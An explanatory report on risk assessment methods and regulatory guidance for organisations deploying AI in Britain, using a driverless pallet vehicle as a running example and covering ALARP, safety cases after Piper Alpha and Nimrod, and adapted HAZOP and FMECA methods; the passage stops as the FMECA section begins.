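# What regulators can give organisations that deploy AI: risk assessment methods and safety guidance

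## Deployers, regulators and the basic ideas of risk assessment

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, whether it built the system or bought it. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system and supplies it to others. Deployers include hospitals, banks, factories and power companies, and in many of these industries they are legally responsible for harm to workers, patients or customers. Most deployers did not build their systems and have few agreed methods for judging whether they are safe. Regulators, the public bodies that enforce the rules in each industry, can help by publishing methods, forms, targets and other guidance.

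Suppose a factory has bought a driverless vehicle, steered by an outside supplier's AI system, to carry pallets from its warehouse to its assembly line. The supplier quotes a pedestrian detection rate, but the factory's manager does not know in what light or on what floors the supplier measured it, or whether the training images included people crouching or half hidden behind a trolley. She also cannot tell whether the next software update will change how the vehicle takes a blind corner, whether the system can detect when dirt covers its camera, or how many people similar vehicles have hit elsewhere. Nobody has told her what rate of near misses would be acceptable. She still has to decide whether to switch the vehicle on, and the factory bears the legal duty.

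### What each side can see

Only the factory's staff know some of the facts relevant to the decision. They know the setting (a floor that is wet by the loading doors every winter), the users (agency workers on the night shift who missed the induction), the workload (forty pallets in the half hour before a shift change) and the backup arrangements, such as whether anyone on site can still do the job with a forklift when the vehicle stops. The supplier has the training data, the full test results, including the bad ones, and the plans for changing the software. An accident can have causes on both sides. For example, a worker might crouch, which the training data hardly covered, on the wet floor, where the vehicle takes twice as long to stop.

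Organisations that buy or deploy AI tools often lack the information they need for a meaningful risk assessment, according to *Levers for the Safe Adoption of AI* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026). The reasons given are undisclosed training data, proprietary systems and fragmented supply chains. The review, written for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British engineering-safety charity, covered 333 sources on critical infrastructure, worker safety and environmental safety. These ranged from peer-reviewed papers to social media posts, so the review is better evidence that the complaint is widespread than of how often it is justified.

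The two roles can also overlap. The UK government's initial guidance to regulators, *Implementing the UK’s AI regulatory principles* (2024), defines developers as those who design, build, train, adapt or combine AI models and applications, and deployers as those who supply or use an AI application to provide a product or service to an end user. Under these definitions, a factory that retrains the steering software on pictures of its own aisles becomes a developer, and one that only uses the system to move its own pallets might count as an end user rather than a deployer. Both are deployers in the plainer sense of whoever puts the system to use.

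### Hazard, risk, control and the safety case

A hazard is something that could cause harm, such as a half-tonne steel vehicle moving along an aisle. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The vehicle is a hazard at any hour, but it poses far less risk in an empty building than at a shift change. A control makes a harm less likely or less severe, such as a speed limiter or a laser scanner that cuts the motor when anything comes within two metres. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are in place, and it does not reach zero while the vehicle moves.

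The likelihood of harm is hard to estimate for AI. An engineer can use records of thousands of brake cables to predict how often one will snap. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper setting out the UK government's policy proposals, names adaptivity and autonomy as the defining traits of AI, and both make this kind of prediction hard. Adaptive systems infer patterns from data and may draw inferences that their programmers never envisaged. Some systems are autonomous, acting without a person's continuing control. The white paper also reports that regulators told ministers a risk assessment should consider the downsides of not using AI. For example, if the vehicle would replace forklifts driven by tired people, there is a risk in not using it.

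In several industries the dutyholder, the person or organisation legally responsible for controlling a risk, has to produce a safety case. This is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The best-known example is offshore oil, which adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988. The factory's safety case would start with a claim, for instance that the vehicle will not seriously injure a pedestrian when it travels at walking pace in four named aisles. It would then give reasons for the claim, such as that the scanner stops the vehicle even when the steering software has detected nothing, and evidence for each reason, such as stopping distances on a wet floor. If the factory changes the aisles, the speed or the software, it has to make the case again.

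### How far a dutyholder must go

Deciding whether something is "acceptably safe" requires a standard. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Great Britain. It enforces a 1974 Act that requires dutyholders to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually talk about reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which in practice is the same test.

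The Court of Appeal defined the phrase in 1949 in Edwards v National Coal Board, a case about a miner who died when an unsupported roadway collapsed. The court held that an employer could leave out a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it required were grossly disproportionate to the risk it averted. A measure therefore remains compulsory even if its burden somewhat outweighs the risk.

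The arithmetic is short. The benefit of a control is

deaths averted per year × years in use × value of preventing one death

and the dutyholder compares that with the cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that the vehicle without a scanner would kill someone once in 2,000 years, that a scanner would remove four fifths of that risk, that the vehicle will run for ten years, and that preventing a death is worth £2 million. The scanner averts 0.0004 deaths a year, or 0.004 over its life, and the benefit is £8,000. At a price of £20,000 it costs 2.5 times what it saves. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would reject it. Under ALARP, if the factory treats a ratio of three as the point where disproportion becomes gross, it has to buy the scanner. Steel barriers along the whole route that achieved the same reduction for £200,000 would cost 25 times the benefit, and the factory could leave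 them out. Neither the Act nor the courts have fixed the ratio, and regulators expect a higher one where the risk is greater.

If the supplier's estimate was wrong and the vehicle would kill someone once in 200 years, the benefit of the barriers rises to £80,000, the ratio falls to 2.5, and the factory must build them. A tenfold error in one figure therefore reverses the legal answer. That figure is the failure rate of the steering AI in this particular building, and it is the figure the manager is least able to check.

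Most dutyholders do not work through such a sum for every control, because following an industry's recognised good practice normally satisfies the law. They compare costs only for what good practice does not cover. Such practice has had little time to form for software that learned to steer from examples. The British state has also not settled how much risk from AI it will accept. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's AI safeguards in *Guardrails for growth*, starting with the need to define the harms and the acceptable risks.

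### What a regulator can issue

The UK government used "tools and guidance" to mean any product a regulator might use to support developers, deployers and end users. For the factory, the main kinds would look like this.

| Kind of help | What the factory might receive |
|---|---|
| Interpretation of existing duties | A statement that the ordinary duty to protect pedestrians on site covers AI-steered vehicles |
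| Method | A procedure for working out, command by command, how the steering could go wrong |
| Template | A blank form with columns for each hazard, its causes, its controls and the person responsible |
| Risk categories | A scale that puts software for spotting scratches near the bottom and automatic braking near the top |
| Numerical target | A maximum yearly chance of death for any one worker |
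| Examples of good practice | A completed assessment from another site with a similar vehicle |
| Regulatory sandbox | A supervised exercise in which regulator and companies work through a new use before anyone seeks approval |
| Shared incident data | A register of collisions and near misses from every site that runs such vehicles |

These differ in how much thinking they leave to the deployer. The manager probably already suspected that a duty applies, and an interpretation confirms it. A template gives her boxes to fill, but she still needs a method to fill them well. With a numerical target, she knows when she can stop, provided she can estimate the vehicle's failure rate, which requires incident data or the supplier's test results.

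British regulators had produced a fair amount of material by early 2024, much of it interpretation and advice. The data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute had published joint guidance on explaining AI decisions to the people affected. Four health bodies ran a shared advice service whose pages for adopters had drawn just over 3,800 visits, which measures reach rather than safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, or ONR (2024), had gone further with a sandbox, in which it and the Environment Agency brought together experts from inside and outside the industry to draft outline safety cases for two possible uses of AI. The sandbox tested whether the existing rules were adequate, and ONR did not update any rules in the process.

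Any of these products can carry more or less legal force. A regulator can prosecute a firm for breaking a binding rule. HSE's Approved Codes of Practice have a special legal status just below binding rules. A factory that departs from a code commits no offence, but if HSE prosecutes it for breaching the duty behind the code, the factory has to prove that it complied in some other way. Firms are free not to follow HSE's ordinary guidance, but those that do follow it will normally be doing enough to comply with the law. Voluntary guidance carries no such assurance. If a factory adopts ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on managing AI risk, an inspector can still find the vehicle unsafe.

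Regulators tend to use softer measures first for new technology. HSE proposes additional legal requirements only when it has found that guidance, a voluntary industry code or a British Standard could not protect people adequately.

### The white paper of 2023 and what followed

In Britain, the question of what regulators should give deployers arose from the government's decision not to legislate. Businesses had complained that a patchwork of legal regimes left them unsure how to comply when they used AI. In the white paper of March 2023, ministers proposed no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law. They gave existing regulators five non-statutory principles to apply: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a route to contest decisions.

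Ministers also chose not to change who is liable. They accepted that placing liability on businesses that use AI but do not develop it could stifle adoption, and that placing too much on developers of general-purpose models, which others use in many ways, could hamper innovation. They wrote that it was too soon to decide between the two. Without a decision, existing law often determines who is responsible. The UK government conceded a year later that some regulators that oversee a single industry may be able to place legal responsibility only on deployers and must rely on persuasion with developers, in which case much depends on the quality of the help deployers get.

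The UK government's requests to regulators were fairly loose. Its white paper expected them to apply the principles to AI within their remits, issue guidance that would "explain and illustrate what compliance looks like", and write joint guidance where remits overlap. An annex added that regulators would need to refer firms to a risk management framework. The white paper mentions templates in a case study of a fictional insurer that could use tools "such as template risk assessments", but not in its list of expectations. The government's press release that day, *UK unveils world leading approach to innovation*, made a firmer promise that within 12 months regulators would issue practical guidance and "other tools and resources like risk assessment templates".

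Guidance that ministers issued in February 2024 came closer to what the factory needs. It suggested that regulators provide tools for AI safety risk assessments, with examples of how to identify risks, which risks to consider and what mitigations to use. It also encouraged regulators to promote knowledge and understanding "rather than setting out step-by-step processes". A deployer without a specialist safety team may want such a process. The UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* announced £10 million for regulators' skills and for practical tools. Ministers also asked several regulators to publish their approach to AI by 30 April, with an analysis of the risks in their sectors, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to AI White Paper*. Ministers planned a second, fuller phase of guidance for that summer.

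After the general election of July 2024, attention moved towards the companies that build the largest models. Labour's manifesto had promised binding regulation for them, according to *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. In *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, the lawyer Toby Bond quoted the new government's first King's Speech, which referred to requirements on those developing "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". No AI bill followed. The law firm Osborne Clarke noted that the King's Speech of May 2026 contained no plans for further AI regulation, but it did include a Regulating for Growth Bill. The bill would give sandboxes a statutory footing, let firms test products under a temporary relaxation of existing rules, and strengthen the duty of regulators such as HSE to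 consider economic growth.

Pressure to change course grew during the autumn. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights objected that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less powerful and badly placed to identify risks. It called for an AI Bill, a new regulator and for responsibility to move to whoever is best able to prevent harm. Two days later Business Quarter, in *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), quoted a government spokesperson as saying, "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". The formal reply to the committee, on 20 November, nevertheless stressed the role of existing regulators. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs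 at the end of that month that countries should agree on international principles before Britain passes a domestic law. The government has set no timetable for such a law. A British deployer in December 2026 therefore has the same duties as before under safety, data protection, equality and consumer law, and whatever help its own regulator has chosen to provide.

### Goal-setting and rule-based law

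How much that help matters depends on the kind of law the deployer works under. Goal-setting law fixes the outcome and leaves the dutyholder to choose the means and argue that they are sufficient. HSE describes the 1974 Act as setting out what dutyholders must achieve but not how. The factory may rely on a scanner, barriers or a very slow vehicle, so long as it can justify the choice. Under rule-based law, the legislator lists requirements and the dutyholder shows that it has met each one. The European Union's AI Act is closer to this type, with separate lists for providers and deployers.

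Goal-setting law copes well with new technology because nobody has to rewrite it when the technology changes. ONR applies the same principles to AI as to any other equipment on a nuclear site, and scales its demands to what the AI does. Where conventional safeguards already control the risk, the dutyholder only has to show that a failure of the AI could not cause harm. However, goal-setting law can leave firms unsure what the regulator will accept. ONR has found that some firms have preconceived ideas about this, and it warns that such caution can keep better methods out of use. With a listed requirement, firms don't have to guess and inspectors can check compliance more easily, but the requirement can also apply to the wrong systems. British ministers rejected a blanket high-risk label for AI in critical infrastructure, arguing that some of it only looks for superficial scratches on machinery.

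Each type of law also depends on a different party understanding the hazard. A rule-maker has to foresee it well enough to write the requirement, while under goal-setting law the dutyholder has to understand it well enough to argue the case. Both conditions are less likely to hold for bought-in AI, because the firm that knows most about the system may be neither the rule-maker nor the dutyholder. In practice, legal systems mix the two types of law. Even in Britain, the law sets specific requirements for some of the more dangerous kinds of work, and a few activities need HSE's consent before they can begin.

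## How safety cases began and how one failed: Piper Alpha and Nimrod

On the evening of 6 July 1988, gas condensate leaked from a pump on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, and exploded. Maintenance crews had been working on the pump and its safety valve, and the night shift restarted the pump without knowing that the valve was missing. The fire then burst the pipelines that joined Piper Alpha to neighbouring platforms. Within two hours 167 people died, and 61 men survived, according to Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster*.

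Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and made 106 recommendations in 1990. He traced much of the disaster to management. He recalled in Drilling Contractor's *Drilling Ahead* that the platform had no procedure for handing over between shifts, and that workers often ignored the permit system meant to show which equipment was out of use. An inspector who checks equipment against a list can easily miss faults like these.

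The rules of the time encouraged that sort of checking. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made*, trace the offshore rules back to licence clauses for onshore drilling from the 1930s. Companies that followed the rules had little reason to study what could go wrong on their own platforms. The Department of Energy enforced the rules while also overseeing oil production, which some saw as a conflict of interest. A government committee considered moving enforcement to HSE, the workplace safety regulator, but in 1980 it recommended leaving it with the department.

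### Who had to prove what, and to whom

Cullen's central recommendation was that every operator write a safety case for each installation and submit it to HSE, which took over offshore safety from the department. Onshore chemical plants had worked under a similar duty since 1984. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations followed in 1992.

The regulations moved offshore safety from rule-based to goal-setting law. An operator now had to identify the major hazards of its own installation, rather than show inspectors that it had taken listed precautions. It also had to demonstrate to HSE that its systems for managing safety were adequate and that the risk to workers was as low as reasonably practicable. From 30 November 1995 it was illegal to run an installation without a safety case that HSE had accepted, so an operator that could not explain how it controlled a hazard could not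 operate, even if it had broken no specific rule.

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that by March 1995 assessors had sent operators 588 formal notes about serious problems. Thirteen concerned problems that the operator had to resolve before HSE would accept the safety case, and the other 575 concerned problems that might prevent acceptance. In a sample of notes, almost 45% were about engineering and 40% were about the analysis of hazards and risks. One operator replaced six mooring lines, and another agreed to add heat protection along the route to its lifeboats. The owner of one drilling rig failed to show that the rig's risks were tolerable, withdrew the case and stopped offering the rig in Britain.

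Many workers misunderstood the change. In a survey of 1,102 people travelling offshore, almost a quarter thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE to the company, and more than a fifth thought HSE was responsible for writing it.

### Building a case from claims, arguments and evidence

The usual structure of a safety case owes much to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014) lists the five parts of his scheme: a claim, the data behind it, a warrant (the reason the data support the claim), a qualification (how certain the claim is), and a rebuttal (a source of uncertainty). Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

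The factory could set out the case for its pallet vehicle as follows. The top claim is still that the vehicle will not seriously injure a pedestrian while moving at walking pace in four named aisles. The argument is that anyone the vehicle might hit must first come within two metres of its front, where a laser scanner will detect them, and that the vehicle can stop in less than two metres. This argument needs three sub-claims. The evidence in this example is invented.

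| Sub-claim | Evidence | Where doubt enters |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner detects anyone two metres ahead and cuts the motor | 500 trials with standing, crouching and half-hidden dummies, without a miss | All the trials used a clean scanner |
| The vehicle then stops in less than two metres | Braking tests with a full load on wet and dry floors; longest stop 1.4 metres | The tyres were new |
| Nobody can step into its path at closer range | A site survey, and barriers at doorways and corners | The surveyor came by day, and the night shift moves the barriers |

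Even the first row is weaker than it looks, because the factory would still have about a 5% chance of seeing 500 successes in a row if the true miss rate were 6 in 1,000. The trials therefore cannot rule out a rate just below that. A manager who is 95% confident in each sub-claim may also be only 85% confident that all three are true, because the three 5% chances of error can add up to 15%.

She should be even less confident in the top claim, because the argument has a gap. A pallet could fall off the vehicle and crush someone without the vehicle touching them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), drawing on the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, calls this deductiveness doubt, meaning that the reasoning may fail even if every sub-claim is true. Evidential doubt concerns the quality of the evidence, such as tests on new tyres. Contextual doubt concerns the conditions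 the case assumes. If a software update lets the vehicle travel faster, the braking tests no longer apply.

### The Nimrod safety case

RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, soon after refuelling in mid-air. Fuel had leaked onto an exposed pipe at about 400°C. All 14 people on board died. The safety case for the aircraft type was about 18 months old.

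BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had drawn up the Nimrod safety case with the Ministry of Defence team that managed the aircraft, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the review, published it in October 2009 and called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

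His most basic criticism was that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. A long record is evidence of safety, but part of this one dated from when the aircraft were newer and used less heavily. The RAF had flown its Nimrods much harder since the late 1990s and had repeatedly postponed their retirement. The fleet also had a history of fuel leaks, which people had come to regard as normal.

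The ministry had also given the work to people who neither flew nor maintained the aircraft. Haddon-Cave (2017) said in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, that nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, had helped to write the safety case and that very few people there knew it existed.

The document was also incomplete. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and another 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's executive summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces. The hazard that destroyed XV230 was among those that nobody had dealt with properly. The case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel could meet hot pipes. The handover and sign-off nevertheless took place during a PowerPoint presentation. A separate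 regulator had to accept each offshore case, whereas the ministry was approving a document that its own team had helped to produce.

Cullen had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases when he led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999. One witness told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. The offshore regulations had been a response to companies that followed rules without thinking about hazards, but some companies were now writing safety cases just as unthinkingly.

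Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when properly used. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases", because they should show how an organisation manages risk without presuming safety. He wanted the armed forces to write them in-house, keep them short and give front-line crews and maintainers a major role. This advice only partly helps a deployer that has bought an AI system, because the supplier still holds the test results.

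### Confirmation bias and the replies to it

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem is more fundamental than bad practice. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among her main objections. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and the writers of a safety case know in advance what they have to conclude. An engineer who has to show that a vehicle stops in time will collect tests in which it stopped. The bias can also spread to the regulator, who reads a long argument for safety and starts to think like the people who wrote it. The abstract of *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) states that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

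Some practitioners doubt that safety cases are more prone to confirmation bias than other methods. In *NYTimes* (2014), an exchange on a safety engineering mailing list, Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs did not suffer badly from the same bias. A contributor to another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew of companies that presented the same evidence for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic bias in how assessors treated it. These are personal observations, and civil aviation has had its own failures, such as the Boeing 737 MAX, which passed certification before two of the aircraft crashed. The comparison suggests that confirmation bias is a problem for any method of approval, including safety cases.

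Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases at the University of York, reject some other criticisms, such as the idea that engineers only write the case once development is over, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. Defenders of safety cases have proposed several ways to limit it.

One is independent challenge. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends that both insiders and outsiders search for defeaters (reasons a claim might be false), because developers have blind spots about their own systems. However, the Nimrod case had an independent adviser and still failed. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York whose work Haddon-Cave recommended, observed that organisations often lack people skilled enough to criticise a case. An outsider also needs the power to withhold approval, as HSE had offshore.

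Another remedy is to put the opposing arguments into the document. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests writing a counter-case that tries to refute the claim. For the factory, someone would have to write the best argument that the vehicle will injure a pedestrian, and might notice that the vehicle reverses at the end of each aisle and has no scanner at the back. A counter-case addresses Leveson's objection because its writer succeeds by finding a fault.

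Other researchers want to measure confidence by giving each claim a probability and calculating how much doubt reaches the top. A NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reported little evidence that any such technique would give trustworthy results in practice. The people who proposed these techniques usually offered one example with a plausible answer and did not test the technique in an experiment or against past cases. A newer proposal, also from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, replaces the human experts who estimate the probabilities with a panel of language models, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but does not ensure they are correct.

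### How much to believe a safety claim

A simpler calculation allows for the possibility that the whole case is mistaken. In *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025) argue that even the most careful claims of extreme safety sometimes prove false in operation, and that risk assessments should account for this. Their reasoning does not depend on negligence or bias, because even the best analysts can make a wrong assumption or miss a hazard.

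Suppose that a safety case claims that the chance of an accident on each use is at most q₁. The assessor has confidence p that the claim is true, and is sure that the chance is no worse than q₂ if it is false. The most that the assessor can then claim for the next use is

p × q₁ + (1 − p) × q₂

*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives an example from an earlier paper in which the claimed risk is one in a billion, confidence in the claim is 99%, and the risk if the claim is wrong is at worst one in a thousand. Together these give a risk of about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. Halving that doubt would halve the risk, while improving the claim to one in a trillion would make almost no difference.

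The calculation also shows the value of a fallback claim, a more modest claim that would still hold if the main one failed. In the talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) imagined that 90% of new airliner models have an accident risk of at most one in 10 million per flight, and that the rest have a risk of one in 100. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of up to about one in 1,000. If separate evidence gives 90% confidence that even a model that fails the main claim has a risk of at most one in 10,000, the upper limit on the passenger's risk falls to about one in 9,000. The factory's speed limiter could support such a claim if it works independently of the steering software and keeps most collisions minor.

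Safe operation then slowly reduces the doubt. An assessor who starts with 80% confidence in a claim of one in 100,000 needs about 1,000 uses without an accident to justify a bound of one in 10,000. The busy factory could complete 1,000 trips within weeks, but those trips support the claim only for the software and aisles used, and they count for less after a major update. The 30 years of Nimrod flights had a similar weakness. Bishop and his co-authors take this as a reason to introduce new systems in small numbers and monitor them closely, as regulators in several industries already do. The formula doesn't provide a value for p, so they suggest that regulators study how often past safety claims in an industry were wrong, and by how much.

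### Measured effects on accidents and leaks

There is little evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents, even in offshore oil, which should offer the best test. HSE's 1995 evaluation examined 13 installations whose safety cases estimated the risk of death before and after planned improvements. Across all 13, the expected number of deaths fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the fall. The estimate did not change for a small, normally unmanned installation that had the highest risk per person in the sample.

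These figures are predictions by the operators and their contractors, who needed HSE to accept the cases, not counts of actual deaths. HSE warned that the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause of the improvement, since companies had also acted on their own after Piper Alpha and had commercial reasons to modernise. In a separate survey of 21 companies, nine said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Most of the others gave more credit to the Cullen report. By the end of 1995, the industry had spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion complying with the regulations.

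Acheampong and his co-authors analysed oil and gas leaks from British offshore installations between 1995 and 2011. Such leaks can lead to fires like the one on Piper Alpha. After adjusting for the number of installations and for their type, age, location and water depth, they found that leaks fell by 3.2% a year, which compounds to about 40% over the period. Major leaks fell faster, from an average of 19 in 1997/98 to 3.6 in 2011/12.

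The authors credit both the operators and the regulator, but their results do not show that safety cases caused the decline. When they added the oil price to the model, the downward trend was no longer statistically significant. Their yearly estimates also stay within about 8% of the 1995 level until 2004, and the large falls come only after that, more than a decade after the regulations. The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, which is hard to reconcile with the falling number of serious leaks and may reflect a problem with the data.

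The study also has no figures from before 1992 and no comparison group of installations without safety cases. A comparison with countries that regulate offshore safety differently would help separate the effect of safety cases from the effect of better technology. When HSE reviewed the 2015 version of the regulations, it left the European Commission to gather EU-wide evidence, because doing its own research could have been slow and expensive.

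## Workplace safety: adapting four industrial methods to an AI-steered vehicle

Unlike the operator of an offshore platform, the factory can start using its driverless pallet vehicle without a safety case or HSE's approval, but it must assess the risk. HSE's view, based on the goal-setting 1974 Act, is that existing law already requires a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, with controls that reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. The assessment should also address cyber security. HSE also oversees AI in the design, manufacture and supply of workplace machinery, so it has some authority over the vehicle's manufacturer as well as the factory.

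HSE's position does not specify how to do the assessment. In its statement at the end of December 2025, HSE described its future work on AI in general terms and promised no new guidance. The current version lists new guidance on how health and safety regulation applies to AI among the work for the 2026/27 financial year, which ends in March 2027. At the end of November 2026, HSE still had the general statement at the top of its list of policy positions, and it does not appear to have published the guidance yet.

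The closest project concerns collaborative robots, or cobots, which work alongside people. According to HSE's *Britain’s health and safety regulator to create its first ever joint industry* (2026), HSE would write practical guidance on cobots with the trade association Automate UK and the Manufacturing Technology Centre. The first stage was due in the summer, but this guidance does not seem to be out either. Andrew Curran, HSE's chief scientific adviser, said that health and safety law was no barrier to adoption but that fear of breaking it was holding firms back.

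### What firms told HSE about their AI

In *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, HSE scientists Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) describe 247 uses of AI in 14 sectors. An anonymous online survey, run mainly on LinkedIn from August to November 2024, supplied 150 of them, and HSE staff added the rest from their own knowledge and contacts. The team excluded 47 other entries, including duplicates, complaints about AI and wish lists.

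Health and safety management accounted for 25.9% of the uses, control of plant or equipment (including driverless vehicles) for 21.0%, monitoring of workers and sites for 16.2%, and maintenance for 3.6%. The remaining third fitted none of these categories. The most common single use, at about a quarter of the total, was generating safety documents such as risk assessments. Some firms also used AI to help with hazard and operability studies, the first of the four methods described below.

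Many users knew little about what they had bought. For 23.5% of the computer vision systems, the entry for the type of AI was "don't know", and Chambers and colleagues suggest that firms often buy ready-made camera systems without realising what is inside them. Respondents worried about over-reliance on AI, loss of skills and unpredictable behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Their controls included human approval of safety-critical outputs, separate safety systems without AI, and outside review. One firm that used GPT-4 to write safety documents had no entry under assurance, although its managers checked the output and did not allow its use in high-risk work.

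The percentages describe the people who chose to answer the survey, not British industry as a whole. The researchers had no time to pilot the questions, and nobody checked the answers on site. An automated classifier sorted the entries into the four broad categories and was right for about 84% of a sample of 100. The data are two years old, and the survey did not measure whether any of the controls prevented accidents.

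HSE has begun to study what happens when safety engineers rely on AI. With support from the UK AI Security Institute, it has researched AI in process safety, the field concerned with fires, explosions and toxic releases at chemical plants and similar sites. This research is probably the project Safe Artificial Intelligence for High Hazard Environments (SAFEHAZ), which the institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists among projects that received up to £200,000 each. A second project, ThinkSHARP, examines cognitive offloading, in which people let a machine do some of the thinking they used to do themselves. In March, HSE (2026) invited engineers and safety professionals to complete a survey for ThinkSHARP. Neither project seems to have published findings yet.

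### HAZOP: searching for hazards with guide words

Colin Chambers of HSE's Science Division, the survey's lead author, presented *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* at a conference in Manchester (Chambers, 2025). The paper adapts four established industrial methods and tries them on a factory vehicle. HSE funded the research, but it does not necessarily reflect HSE policy, so a factory that copies the approach cannot assume that it will satisfy an inspector.

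The vehicle, which closely resembles the one in the earlier examples, is a small driverless flatbed that carries raw materials to machines and finished parts to the next station. It has no guide wires or magnetic tracks to follow. An AI "black box" makes all the steering and speed decisions using cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Chambers calls the worksheets "conceptual" and gives no test results or operating records to support their figures, which serve only to illustrate the methods.

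A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured group discussion that chemical engineers developed in the 1960s. The team divides a design into parts, lists each part's parameters, such as flow or pressure, and combines every parameter with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For "no" and "flow", the team asks how a pipe could run dry, what would happen next and what would prevent it. Working through the fixed list makes people consider failures they might otherwise skip. For the pallet vehicle, "more" and "speed" would cover arriving too fast at the wet floor by the loading doors, and "reverse" and "direction" would lead the team to discuss the missing rear scanner.

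These guide words suit equipment whose faults appear as too much or too little of something, but a vision system can misjudge a scene while every component works as designed. Chambers therefore adds guide words for the ways AI tends to fail, including "drift", the decline in performance as conditions move away from those in the training data.

| Guide word | What the vehicle might do | Possible causes |
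|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | Take a reflective floor for open space | Glare; sensors out of calibration |
| Bias amplification | Miss certain kinds of object, such as dark ones | Too little variety in the training data |
| Overconfidence | Overestimate its clearance and try a risky manoeuvre | Nobody has properly checked the system's confidence scores |
| Drift | Move more and more erratically over the months | Changes in the workplace; ageing equipment |
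| Generalisation failure | Respond wrongly to an arrangement of obstacles it has not met before | Too few unusual situations in training |

The factory can supply only part of this. Its staff know where the floor shines and when the sun comes through the loading doors, but they cannot inspect the training data or carry out most of the actions that Chambers recommends, such as retraining on unusual cases and building uncertainty estimates into the route planning. The method is meant for traditional engineers working with AI specialists. A factory without such specialists would have to involve the supplier in the analysis, and it is easiest to insist on that before paying for the vehicle.

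A HAZOP also depends on choosing the right guide words. Molloy (2022) had earlier adapted the method to the perception systems of autonomous vehicles, explained why particular sets of guide words were chosen, and partially analysed a road vehicle. Chambers does not report testing his new words against past accidents, or having two teams analyse the same vehicle, one with the old list and one with the new. Either test would show whether the new words help engineers find hazards that experienced engineers would otherwise have missed.

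System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson helped to develop, treats safety as a property of the whole system instead of working from a list of component failures. The analyst maps who or what controls what, then asks when each command would be dangerous to give, to withhold, or to give too early or too late. For example, telling the vehicle to stop is safe in an empty aisle but may be dangerous when a forklift is following closely. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied STPA to three types of AI, from simple linear regression to generative models, and found that its main concepts and steps still worked but needed adjusting for problems such as opaque models and complex outputs.

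### FMECA: ranking failures by multiplication

A long list of hazards needs an order of priority. Failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) provides one. Engineers go through a system component by component, write down each way it can fail and what the failure would do to the whole system, and then rank the results. A common way of ranking gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, and occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen. Detection is how likely the failure is to escape notice, so a high score is bad. The engineers multiply the three:

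risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Chambers scored four failures of the factory vehicle.

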